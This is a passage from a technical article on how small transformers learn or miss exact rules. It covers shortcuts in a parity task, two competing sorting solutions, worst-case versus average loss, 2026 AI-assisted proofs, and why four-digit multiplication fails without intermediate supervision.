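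The one-layer, one-head models showed the opposite pattern. Ten of them learned the rule from balanced data, so they were large enough to learn it. None did at $r = 0.9$, where the shortcut seems to have prevented them from learning the rule within 15,000 epochs, although the balanced data also contained five times as many counterexamples. One-layer models with two heads rarely learned the rule at any ratio, so the evidence of harm comes mainly from the one-head models.

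### From the largest integer to the sum

At $r = 0.9$, models of every kind learned the shortcut first. By the first measurement, accuracy was nearly perfect on examples that fit the shortcut and close to zero on those that didn't. The two-layer models that later succeeded began to improve on the examples that didn't fit a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs into training. Their accuracy on ordinary examples stayed at about 99%, so they had not just learned to answer the opposite of the shortcut. The one-layer, one-head models never scored above 3% on the adversarial test.

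The models' attention changed in the same way. On a sample input, the trapped one-layer, one-head models ended training with 99% of their attention on the largest integer. Two-layer, two-head models put an average of 22% of their attention there if they had succeeded and 62% if they had not. These measurements are consistent with a switch from one mechanism to another, but they don't show what caused the switch.

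### Where the gradient goes

The researchers' explanation is that the shortcut saturates, so once a model follows it confidently, each exception produces a much larger gradient than an ordinary example. In a two-layer model, these larger gradients could then build the true rule in a layer or head that the shortcut doesn't use, but in a one-layer model both rules would have to compete for the same parameters.

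To test this, they computed the gradient separately on each group of examples. In the two-layer, two-head models at $r = 0.9$, the gradient from the exceptions was 16.8 times as large as the gradient from the ordinary examples. On balanced data the ratio was 0.99. But in the one-layer, one-head models the ratio was 8.8, and those models stayed trapped in the shortcut, so a large gradient from the exceptions is not enough for a model to escape it.

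We should expect a ratio of about 9 from any model that has settled on the shortcut with 90% confidence. Each exception then pulls about nine times as hard as each ordinary example, but there are nine ordinary examples for every exception, so the two groups pull equally hard in total, as with the 95% heuristic earlier.

By the same calculation, a ratio of 16.8 means that the total gradient from the exceptions in the two-layer models was nearly twice that from the ordinary examples. This imbalance could be a result of learning the true rule rather than its cause. The researchers suggest that the reorganisation inside these models further reduced the gradient from ordinary examples. They did not reweight the examples to change the balance directly, so the evidence that the balance drives the switch is correlational.

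There is a further difficulty, because a working shortcut also weakens the gradient towards the true rule. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated that when the model's confidence matches the shortcut's accuracy, what remains is

$$4r(1-r)$$

of the gradient there would be without the shortcut. This is 84% at $r = 0.7$ and 36% at $r = 0.9$. The size of the gradient would therefore predict the most success on balanced data and the least at $r = 0.9$, the reverse of what happened in the two-layer models.

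A lack of remaining loss can't explain why the models are trapped either. A model that follows the shortcut with 90% confidence has a loss of 0.325 nats, compared with 0.693 for guessing, so the shortcut removes only about half of the loss. The one-column carry rule removed 99% of it.

The researchers also measured whether the gradients from the two groups pointed in opposite directions. On balanced data, the gradients conflicted early in training, but the conflict later eased and the two-layer, two-head models still failed. Persistent conflict therefore did not cause the failure. The researchers attribute it to the lack of saturation, but balanced data also differ from the other data in other ways.

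### What the shortcut could teach

One difference is that the shortcut requires the model to tell odd integers from even ones. The integers reach a transformer as separate tokens, with nothing to mark 14 as even. On balanced data, the parity of a single integer does not help to predict the answer, so the model has little to learn from until it can combine all five. At $r = 0.9$, the parity of the largest integer helps before then, and the model needs the same distinction to add up all five.

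The researchers' measurements fit this explanation. They checked how closely the attention heads' output tracked whether an integer was odd or even, on a scale with a maximum here of 0.867. In the two-layer, two-head models at $r = 0.9$, the value was already 0.80 when attention depended most strongly on the integers' size, and 0.864 when the models first learned the true rule. On balanced data it was only 0.28 at the end of training. In the trapped one-layer, one-head models it reached 0.74, so they too had learned much of this distinction but did not use it to compute the sum. This explanation is also untested. One test would be to first teach models to tell odd integers from even ones, then train them on balanced data.

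It would also help explain why Qiu and colleagues found the opposite effect. They trained small networks without attention to compute the parity of one set of bits, while the parity of a smaller, separate set served as the shortcut. Learning that shortcut gives a network no information about the bits that matter. The networks took longer to learn the true rule when the shortcut was present, and the delay grew sharply once the shortcut and the true rule agreed in more than about 80% of examples. Even at 99% agreement, networks that received a constant supply of new examples eventually learned the true rule perfectly.

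Alternatively, the shortcut may help by making some weights grow. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found that networks can learn parity in fewer steps from a small, repeated dataset than from a large one. In a simple two-layer network, the gradient on the first layer is proportional to the weights in the second, which start small. Chance patterns in a small dataset make the second layer grow faster, which speeds up learning in the first. Using random labels in the initial phase also sped up learning, so an early signal can help even if it is unrelated to the task. In their transformers, enlarging the initial weights that determine attention scores narrowed the gap between small and large datasets. Enlarging the same weights before training on balanced data in the five-integer task would test whether the shortcut helps there by making weights grow.

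The failures on balanced data may also depend on the amount of data and training. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers on parity without a shortcut, using 18-bit strings in which only nine bits counted towards the parity. With 2,400 examples, a transformer got 99.3% of the training examples right but only 53.7% of new ones, because it had memorised the data. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, it did no better than guessing even on the training examples. With 100,000 steps, it learned the rule perfectly. A network can therefore fail to learn parity for different reasons, even with no shortcut to saturate.

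### Changes to the task and to weight decay

When the integers ranged only from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head models succeeded in all ten runs at every ratio, including on balanced data, so they did not need the shortcut to learn the rule. But a smaller range also leaves fewer integers to sort into odd and even, so this result does not show which explanation is correct.

In another version, the shortcut was the parity of the first integer instead of the largest. The two-layer, two-head models again did better as the shortcut became more reliable, succeeding in 0, 20 and 23 of 30 runs. The one-layer, one-head models succeeded in 1, 7 and 2 runs, so a moderately reliable shortcut may have helped them too.

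The researchers also replaced parity with the remainder after division by 3. In this task, a shortcut carries no information at $r = 1/3$. With the first integer's remainder as the shortcut, the two-layer, two-head models never succeeded at that ratio, but they succeeded in 28 of 30 runs at $r = 0.15$ and 27 at $r = 0.5$. A shortcut that is usually wrong can still be useful, because it identifies an unlikely answer.

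When the shortcut was the largest integer's remainder, a second layer no longer helped. One-layer, one-head models succeeded in 15 of 30 runs at $r = 0.5$, more than any two-layer models did. The threshold between one and two layers therefore holds for only some of these tasks, but an informative shortcut had some form of advantage over an uninformative one in all of the 30-run comparisons.

Many of the models that learned the true rule later lost it. The table shows results for a weight decay of 0.1. With a weight decay of 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head models learned the true rule at $r = 0.9$, but 15 of those 21 later came close to following the shortcut again. Some models also fell back at 0.1. These networks may have kept part of the shortcut after learning the true rule, as did the networks that Qiu and colleagues studied, which kept the shortcut's neurons.

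The task is also much simpler than predicting text. Each input has a single answer, and at $r = 0.9$ one in ten examples contradicts the shortcut. A language model's parameters receive gradients from many unrelated tokens, which could obscure the signal from rare exceptions. An experiment on isolated parity problems cannot show how often a shortcut would help under those conditions.

### When exceptions are rare or uninformative

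The simplest account of gradient starvation predicts that a more reliable shortcut makes a better rule harder to learn. The results for two-layer models contradict this up to $r = 0.9$, but the trend must reverse at some higher $r$, because at $r = 1$ the two rules agree on every training example and the data give no reason to prefer the sum. In several of the clearest examples in *Gradient Starvation*, the two rules also agree on every training example. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) similarly proves that when a two-layer network learns the parity of two bits and the correlation is as strong as possible, a simpler shortcut inevitably comes to dominate the true rule.

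With a limited dataset, the incentive can disappear before $r$ reaches 1. A network can memorise a small number of exceptions, which then no longer produce any gradient. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues argue that shortcuts are especially harmful when combined with memorised exceptions. One of Paren's experiments shows how this might happen. The training data contained five simple features that were each right 60% of the time and a more complex one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly but often failed to use the complex feature when it involved ten or more bits. They could learn a 16-bit feature from the same number of examples when it was the only feature present. The comparison is not exact, because the extra features also made the inputs longer.

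More data can remove the problem. In a simpler test with two features, Paren's transformers learned to use the more reliable one in every case when they had at least 80,000 examples and were trained for a correspondingly long time.

More data may not help if the exceptions are uninformative. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings in which some bits had been flipped at random, then tested them on clean strings. They chose a rule for which a simpler function was about equally accurate on the noisy data, so the loss did not favour the true rule. The transformers learned the simpler function. When they added a loss term that rewarded functions whose output changes more often when a single bit flips, the same kind of network could learn the true rule. This worked only for a narrow range of weights on the added term, and generally failed on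 a task where the simpler function was clearly more accurate on the noisy data.

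## Sorting numbers: two solutions with the same training loss

In the parity task, a model that followed the shortcut still had plenty of loss left to remove. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of numbers, a task where networks can remove nearly all the loss in two different ways. The trained networks sorted random lists of the training length perfectly, but only some could also sort longer lists, depending on their random starting weights.

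Each training list holds 16 different integers, drawn at random from a range such as 1 to 256. A transformer writes them out in ascending order, so after writing 37 it has to find the smallest number in the list greater than 37. Each transformer has two layers, with one attention head per layer, and gets no information about positions in the list. One attention layer is enough to sort, so the second is spare capacity. Training ran for 60,000 steps, with 4,096 new lists at each step, and continued long after accuracy had reached 100%.

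### What happens without the second attention layer

Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Nearly all the networks either still sorted perfectly or got almost no lists right. The researchers call the networks that can sort without the layer single-stage and the ones that need it two-stage. Every network needed the first attention layer.

Suppose a list contains 37, 41, 52 and 60, and the model has just written 37. In a single-stage network, the first attention layer puts most of its weight on 41 and some on larger numbers such as 52. The layer passes on a weighted mix of these candidates, and the rest of the network picks out 41. The answer is sometimes right even when the wrong candidate gets the most attention. Gatmiry and colleagues infer from this that attention only narrows down the candidates and later computation selects one. At the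 training length, about 3.6 numbers get more than 4% of the attention.

In a two-stage network, the first attention layer finds a rough upper limit for the number after 37, say 52. The second layer looks for the next number between 37 and 52 instead of searching the whole list. At typical gaps between neighbouring numbers, the first layer attends to the correct next number about 86% of the time and the second about 99.5%. To test whether the limit matters, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a number of their choice while the current number was 250. The second layer's attention usually landed between 250 and the chosen number. It moved up as they raised the chosen number, but levelled off at around 300.

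Each layer's role also depends on the gap between the current number and the next. Most two-stage networks can find the next number without the second attention layer when it is only 1 higher, but they fail at larger gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues also redirected each layer's attention to a wrong number to see whether the network would output that number instead. At gaps of 20 or more, redirecting the first layer's direct contribution to the output had almost no effect, while redirecting the second layer changed the answer nearly every time.

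### Why only one solution works on longer lists

With 16 numbers between 1 and 256, neighbours in the sorted list are about 15 apart on average, and 6.25% of gaps are exactly 1. That share is the length of the list divided by the size of the range, so it rises to 25% for 64 numbers and 50% for 128. A list of 256 numbers must contain every integer in the range, so every gap is 1.

Single-stage networks cannot reliably sort runs of consecutive integers, even at the training length. Such runs were almost absent from training. There are 241 sets of 16 consecutive integers between 1 and 256, and about $10^{25}$ possible sets of 16, so the probability that a random list is one long run is

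$$\frac{241}{\binom{256}{16}} \approx 2.4\times 10^{-23}.$$

The table extends the calculation to shorter runs, with a longer run counting once for every shorter run inside it. Training used about 246 million lists.

| Consecutive integers | Expected runs per list of 16 | Expected runs in all of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 230 million |
| 4 | 0.0026 | 650,000 |
| 8 | $7.8\times10^{-9}$ | 2 |
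| 16 | $2.4\times10^{-23}$ | $6\times10^{-15}$ |

Training would therefore include many pairs of consecutive integers but only about two runs of eight. A random list of 128 numbers, by contrast, contains 0.87 runs of eight on average. Even a loss of 1,000 nats on every list made up of a single run would add only about $2\times10^{-20}$ nats to a network's average loss.

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained networks on lists of 32 numbers, and the single-stage ones still got 89% of the numbers right on lists that were one long run. If errors were independent, fewer than 3% of such lists would be fully correct. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers, where close neighbours are common, made no errors on such runs.

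Two-stage networks trained on at least 12 numbers got runs of every length right, although their training data also contained no runs of 16. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the first layer can specialise in close neighbours because the second handles wide gaps. The first layer's shortlist also grows more slowly than in single-stage networks, holding 3.1 numbers rather than 8.7 at eight times the training length.

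Two of their results complicate this explanation. Networks with two attention heads per layer could sort longer lists even when they used only one layer, so the failure comes from relying on a single head rather than a single layer. Two heads might divide the work as two layers do, but this is a conjecture. The two-stage solution is also not exact in the sense used here. When Gatmiry and colleagues tested lists with one very wide gap, every network failed once the gap was large enough, though two-stage networks usually handled wider gaps than the others. Random long lists rarely contain wide gaps, so the tests of length don't reveal this weakness.

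### How the starting weights decide the outcome

In one experiment with numbers up to 128, Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 networks whose two layers both started with random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. Of these, 26% became two-stage. When they raised the second layer's standard deviation to 0.013, all the networks became two-stage, and when they raised the first layer's to 0.012 instead, none did.

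They suggest that larger starting weights produce larger gradients, so the layer that starts with them develops first. If the first layer learns to sort on its own, little loss remains to train the second, which would be a form of gradient starvation between layers. In single-stage networks, the second layer almost never attends to the number that the network is about to output, as we would expect if it had never learned to contribute to sorting. A more direct test would be to take a network whose first layer can already sort, give the second layer larger weights and continue training.

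The outcome also depends on how hard the task is for the network. Nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers up to 64, and most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. Giving each number a longer vector made two-stage networks less common. With numbers up to 256, all networks were two-stage at a vector length of 32, and none were two-stage at 80.

Between 60,000 and 100,000 training steps, none of 775 networks switched between the single-stage and two-stage solutions. The same architecture can learn the two-stage solution from other starting weights, so this comes close to blocking. It differs from the carry rule, where the heuristic's exceptions keep producing a gradient, because here the exceptions are so rare that they produce almost no gradient when the loss is averaged.

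### The reversal on finding the minimum

The simpler solution is sometimes the better one. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to report only the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Networks again differed in how much they needed the second attention layer, but this time the single-stage ones did better on longer lists.

Two-stage networks do badly when many numbers lie close to the minimum. By a rough calculation, a list of 16 has 0.4 other numbers within 100 of its minimum on average, and a list of 256 has about six. Single-stage networks cope better with crowding but worse with repeats. If the minimum has an attention score of $a_1$ and $n$ copies of the next-smallest number each have a score of $a_2$, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

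$$a_1 - a_2 > \log n.$$

With 100 copies, the difference has to exceed 4.6. But repeats become a serious problem only in much longer lists. In a list of 256, the next-smallest number has a second copy about 6% of the time. As lists get longer, crowding therefore becomes a problem before repeats do, and the solution that handles crowding does better.

In a third task, making up a sum of money from the largest coins available, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better on larger sets of coins, but the pattern was weaker than in sorting. Which solution will work on longer inputs depends on which rare inputs each one fails on and whether those inputs become common, not on how simple or complex the solution is.

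### Average loss and worst-case loss

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) make a general argument about failures of this kind in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. For rules that have a definite right answer, they argue, researchers should aim not for a low average loss but for exact learning, a concept that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. Exact learning means getting the rule right on every possible input. If $\ell(x,\theta)$ is the loss on input $x$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and each input has one correct answer, the average and worst-case losses are

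$$L_{\text{average}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,[\ell(x,\theta)], \qquad L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \sup_{x}\,\ell(x,\theta).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of training inputs, and the supremum is taken over all valid inputs, however rare. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a single mistake raises the worst-case loss to 1.

György and colleagues say that a learner has picked up a statistical shortcut when its worst-case loss is far above the best possible. This definition is broader than the one used so far, because the learner need not rely on a feature from outside the task's rule. Both single-stage and two-stage networks have picked up shortcuts in this sense, since even a two-stage network fails on very wide gaps. Worst-case loss therefore cannot be used to rank the two solutions, although one is much more useful.

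*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) proposes a more graded measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest size up to which a model gets every input right. Sato had Qwen2.5 models multiply two numbers without showing any working. The versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The 3-billion version was more accurate than the 1.5-billion one (79.3% against 75.9%) but had a shorter horizon (15 against 20). The horizon is less stable than accuracy because one new mistake on small numbers can shorten it drastically.

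### How many examples exact learning needs

György and colleagues prove that a learner may need an enormous number of random examples to identify a rule exactly. Take a set of candidate rules that answer yes or no, and a fixed distribution of inputs. Let $p$ be the probability that two of the rules disagree on a random input, for whichever pair disagrees least often. The learner sees $n$ independent examples, all labelled correctly by one of the rules. If

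$$n < \frac{1}{2p},$$

then for every learner there is at least one rule in the set that it fails to identify with probability at least 1/4.

With probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at least $1-np$, those two rules agree on every example. The learner then sees the same data whichever rule is true, so it must be wrong under at least one of them.

György and colleagues apply this to a simple case, linear classifiers over binary inputs. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input bits and outputs yes if the sum reaches a threshold. The input is $d$ random bits, read as two binary numbers of $d/2$ bits each. Linear classifiers can express both the rule that the left number is greater than or equal to the right one and the rule that it is strictly greater. The rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which has probability $2^{-d/2}$, so a learner needs at least $2^{d/2-1}$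 examples to be reliable on both. For two 32-bit numbers, that is about 2.1 billion examples.

This result leaves open the possibility that a learner succeeds on one rule because it is biased toward that rule. A second theorem covers learners with no such bias, provided that the input distribution has the same symmetry. For example, a simple fully connected network trained by gradient descent treats its input positions alike, and it also treats the two labels alike if its last layer starts from suitably symmetric random weights. Swapping the two numbers and exchanging "yes" with "no" turns "greater than or equal" into "strictly greater", so the network isn't biased toward either rule. György and colleagues say that a similar result holds for transformers. A transformer does distinguish positions, but exchanging the symbols 0 and 1 along with the two labels also turns one rule into the other.

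A model that learned the wrong one of the two rules for 32-bit numbers would make a mistake on one random input in 4.3 billion, so its average loss would be almost the same as if it had learned the right one.

### Replies to the argument

The bound applies to learners that passively receive random examples and have no bias toward the right rule. Sorting shows how much the second condition matters, because such a bias can lead a learner to the right answer on inputs it has never seen. Two-stage networks sort long runs of consecutive integers without having seen any in training. The training data also fit a rule that sorts everything except such runs, but these networks did not learn that rule.

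Choosing examples instead of sampling them at random can also greatly reduce how many are needed. György and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin classifier, which draws the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, can learn any linear classification rule over $d$ bits exactly from a suitable set of at most $2d+2$ examples. For two 32-bit numbers, 130 examples would be enough instead of billions. But whoever chooses them has to know the rule already, and a set that works for this classifier would probably not work for a neural network.

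*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that a large enough ensemble of neural networks, in the limit of infinite width, can learn to add binary numbers exactly with high probability. The training set splits addition into local rules, such as how to add two bits or pass on a carry, and has one example for each case. Each network applies these rules repeatedly, and a rounding step removes small errors each time. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 training examples, although there are about a million possible pairs.

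Back de Luca and colleagues train their networks to minimise an average squared error, so an average loss does not in itself prevent exact learning. But in their training data, unlike in ordinary text, every local rule has its own example and no rule is rare. A later section on graph connectivity describes a less artificial setting in which the choice of training data can also determine which of two mechanisms a transformer learns.

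Minimising a standard loss can even undo an exact solution. György and colleagues cite an experiment by Guy Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved a logic problem exactly. When he trained it to predict the next token on examples of the same problem, it stopped being exact. György and colleagues compare this to the number-comparison task, in which gradient descent moves towards the maximum-margin classifier, which is exact only if the dataset is very large or carefully chosen.

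They also argue from the behaviour of large models, and this part of their case has become outdated faster than the rest. In mid-2025, they wrote that frontier systems regularly failed easy deductive problems. Their evidence included elementary word problems and a travel-planning test on which GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time. They conceded that more work on benchmarks might remove such mistakes for practical purposes, but expected people to keep finding new ones.

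Sato found new errors in January 2026. GPT-5.2 multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 correctly, then gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. It also wrongly said that the string 11000 contains an odd number of ones. The model had no calculator, and the multiplication prompt asked for only the answer, so these tests are weak evidence of what it could do with tools or written working.

### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

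Later in 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's models proved the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, in every dimension. It reports that they also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

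These proofs show that systems built on language models can produce extremely long deductions with no errors in the final version. They are hard to reconcile with the view that statistical training makes a system unfit for sound deduction. They don't contradict the theorems, which concern the number of random examples needed to identify a rule.

It also doesn't show that the models reason without mistakes. A process that got 99.9999% of lines right and never corrected itself would complete 17 million lines without an error only about four times in a hundred million. A proof checker makes such accuracy unnecessary, because it rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. György and colleagues had already pointed out that when a formal system guarantees correctness, imperfect learning can slow the search but cannot make the result wrong.

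OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes a general-purpose reasoning model that solved an open problem without special training in mathematics or a program to guide it through proof strategies. Mathematicians checked the proof. But OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of problems, and one success doesn't show how it performs in the worst case.

OpenAI's largest release better shows how often its model succeeded. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of related results. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others,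 according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Exact learning would require the right answer on every well-posed problem, which is a much higher standard than solving some very hard ones.

A formal proof also guarantees only the formal statement. György and colleagues warned that translating between ordinary language and a formal system would remain a source of error. A team led by Anders Hansen later found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid motion did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. For the Riemann hypothesis, separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the same statement as in Lean's library.

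The proofs are also limited as evidence about the effect of per-token loss. Developers train large models in several stages, often with different data and losses, so the ability to produce such proofs may come in large part from stages other than next-token prediction.

The proofs are even weaker evidence about the mechanisms inside the models. Single-stage and two-stage networks both correctly sort random lists of 16 numbers, and Gatmiry and colleagues could tell them apart only by removing a layer or choosing unusual lists. Similarly, confirming every line of a proof gives no information about whether an exact mechanism or a collection of heuristics produced it.

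## Four-digit multiplication: most digits right, most products wrong

The sorting networks all mastered their training task, but transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers can stop far short of that, even though their loss could still fall a lot. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products. It had to write each product without intermediate steps. The factors and products were all written in reverse, with the units digit first.

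The network got about 81% of digits right, but only about 1% of products. Both figures levelled off after 13 passes through the data and had not changed after 60. The network did no better on the products it had trained on, so it hadn't memorised them. A network with 12 layers and eight heads got 80% of digits and 1% of products right.

### Where the errors are

Bai and colleagues recorded a loss curve for each of the product's eight digits, from $c_0$ (the units) to $c_7$. The curves show that the network learned $c_0$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_7$ but failed on the four in the middle. If the errors were instead spread evenly and independently, with each digit right 81% of the time, about 18% of products ($0.81^8$) would be right.

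If the 81% is an average over eight digits and the network always gets the first two and last two right, its accuracy on the middle four averages 62%. If its errors on those four were independent, it would get $0.62^4$, or 15%, of products right, still far more than 1%.

Bai and colleagues don't define the digit figure, so it may include tokens other than digits. Their format puts half a dozen separator characters between the problem and the answer, and these are easy to predict because they never change. If the figure includes six such tokens, accuracy on the middle digits is only about 33%, and independent errors would leave only 1.3% of products correct. The errors may instead be spread so evenly that nearly every product contains at least one. Teacher forcing can't explain the gap, because a network that runs on its own output also has only correct digits as input until its first mistake.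 On any of these readings, the network gets the middle digits right less than two thirds of the time.

### Why the middle digits need so much of the input

Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two factors, again numbered from the units. Long multiplication adds up the partial products $a_ib_j$ column by column:

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

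Here $r_k$ is the carry out of column $k$, with $r_{-1}=0$, and $\hat{c}_k$ is the running sum, from which both the digit and the next carry follow. For 47 × 68, the calculation goes like this:

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 74 | 5 | 79 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 7 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
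| 3 | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The product of 47 and 68 is 3196. Changing the 8 to a 9 gives 3243. The hundreds digit goes from 1 to 2 because the carry into that column rises from 7 to 8, even though the column's only digit product, 4 × 6, doesn't involve the 8.

With four-digit factors, $c_0$ depends on one partial product, $c_1$ on three, $c_2$ on six, $c_3$ on ten, $c_4$ on 13, $c_5$ on 15, and $c_6$ and $c_7$ on all 16. A carry can be as large as 35, compared with at most 1 when adding two numbers.

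These partial products don't all matter equally. If a network leaves out only $a_0b_0$, which can affect $c_3$ only through a chain of three carries, it would still get $c_3$ right about 98% of the time, by a rough calculation. If it instead leaves out only $a_1b_2$, which is in the same column as $c_3$, it is right only when that product ends in zero, which happens 27% of the time. A good approximate method therefore exists, but, much as with parity, a network gains little from building part of it until it has all four products in the column.

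By this count, $c_7$ should be one of the hardest digits, yet the network learned it early. The network predicts $c_7$ last, so under teacher forcing it already has the true values of the other seven digits. In 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, for example, the products that match the last seven digits are ten million apart, and rounding the factors to 8,000 and 5,000 is enough to choose the right one. An estimate within five million is enough for $c_7$, but $c_6$ needs one within 500,000 and $c_3$ one within 500. A network can therefore get the lowest digits from a few partial products and the highest from a rough estimate of the whole product, but neither method helps much with the middle digits.

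Other experiments also found that learning starts at both ends. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports this for transformers that multiply 50-digit numbers by a single digit. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) plots the loss for each digit in five-digit by one-digit multiplication and finds that transformers learn the digits semi-independently.

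### Loss and gradient for each digit

Bai and colleagues measured the loss on each digit and the size of its gradient. The losses on $c_0$ and $c_1$, and then on $c_7$, fell to almost zero early in training, as did the gradients from these digits. The loss on $c_2$ fell later. The losses on $c_3$ to $c_6$ levelled off and stayed there, although by then these four digits supplied nearly all of the gradient.

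Gradient starvation does not fit this result, because nothing in the network predicts the middle digits well. The network also failed to find the 98% method for $c_3$, which would have removed most of the loss on that digit. It therefore missed the exact mechanism even though there was still a lot of loss to remove.

Training produced gradients, but they didn't lead to a better mechanism. If an attention head shifts slightly towards one of the digits it needs while the rest of the calculation is missing, the loss hardly changes, so training doesn't consistently move the head further in that direction. Single examples can still produce large gradients, but these largely cancel out across examples.

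Averaging the loss over tokens doesn't explain this failure well either. Once the outer digits produce no gradient, the average gradient has the same direction as the gradient from the middle digits alone. It is only smaller, and an optimiser like Adam largely compensates for that. Learning the outer digits first may still have left the network in a state where the middle ones were hard to learn. Training a network on only the middle digits from the start would test this, but Bai and colleagues don't report trying it.

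They describe the final state as a local optimum, but the curves would look much the same if the network were stuck in a very flat region with a way out that training had not found.

### Two ways to learn the exact method

The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when researchers first trained it to write out all the intermediate steps before the answer, then gradually removed those steps. For 47 × 68, such steps would include 47 × 8 = 376, 47 × 60 = 2820 and their sum. At each new pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the problem and the answer were left. Training took 13 passes.

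*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced this method. GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter language model, trained this way got 99% of products of two nine-digit numbers right without writing any steps, compared with none after ordinary training.

In the last stage, with all the steps removed, the network trains on the same data and with the same loss as in ordinary training, and it stays accurate. The ordinary loss is therefore compatible with the exact method, but training with it from random starting weights didn't produce that method. In Van den Broeck's experiment, by contrast, training on next tokens made a hand-built exact solution inexact.

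The order and speed of removal also affect accuracy. When Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on seven-digit factors, accuracy briefly fell to zero partway through and then recovered. Accuracy did not fully recover when they deleted tokens from the end of the steps instead of the beginning, or deleted 16 at a time instead of eight.

Bai and colleagues also found a method that needs no written steps. They added a second training target, the running sum $\hat{c}_k$, which two attention heads in the second layer had to predict through a simple linear readout. For 47 × 68, the targets would be 56, 79, 31 and 3. If $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$, the total loss is

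$$L = L_{\text{tokens}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new target. The network reached 99% accuracy. It again learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ first, then $c_2$, $c_3$, $c_4$ and $c_6$, and finally $c_5$.

These results rule out the explanation that two layers are too few. They don't show which part of ordinary training caused the failure, because both methods give the network correct intermediate results that are missing from the ordinary data. Neither experiment removed an approximate rule to see whether the network would then learn the exact method, so they don't show that an approximate rule blocked the exact one.

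### How the successful network multiplies

A two-layer network has only two rounds of attention to gather up to 16 partial products. The attention patterns of the network trained with disappearing steps suggest that it spreads the work over many token positions. At each position, a first-layer head attends to one digit from each factor, so the vector there can represent their product. The second layer collects these stored products when they are needed.

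To compute $c_2$, for example, the network needs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, as well as the products that determine the carry. One first-layer head stores $a_1b_1$ at the position of the digit $b_2$, and another stores $a_0b_2$ there. The position of $b_0$ holds the pair $a_2$ and $b_0$, and the position of $c_0$ holds the products for the carry. The second layer then attends to these positions.

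Bai and colleagues supported this account by changing one input digit at a time and measuring the effect on each output digit. In the successful network, the middle digits responded to the input digits that determine them in long multiplication. In the ordinary network, they did not respond properly to some of the lower input digits. Linear probes also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network. The researchers call their account partial, and attention patterns alone can't prove that the network uses each stored product as they describe.

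The network trained to predict running sums developed a similar arrangement, but one of its heads attended at once to all the digits needed for an answer digit. The two training methods therefore seem to have led to different versions of the calculation.

### Loss plateaus that end

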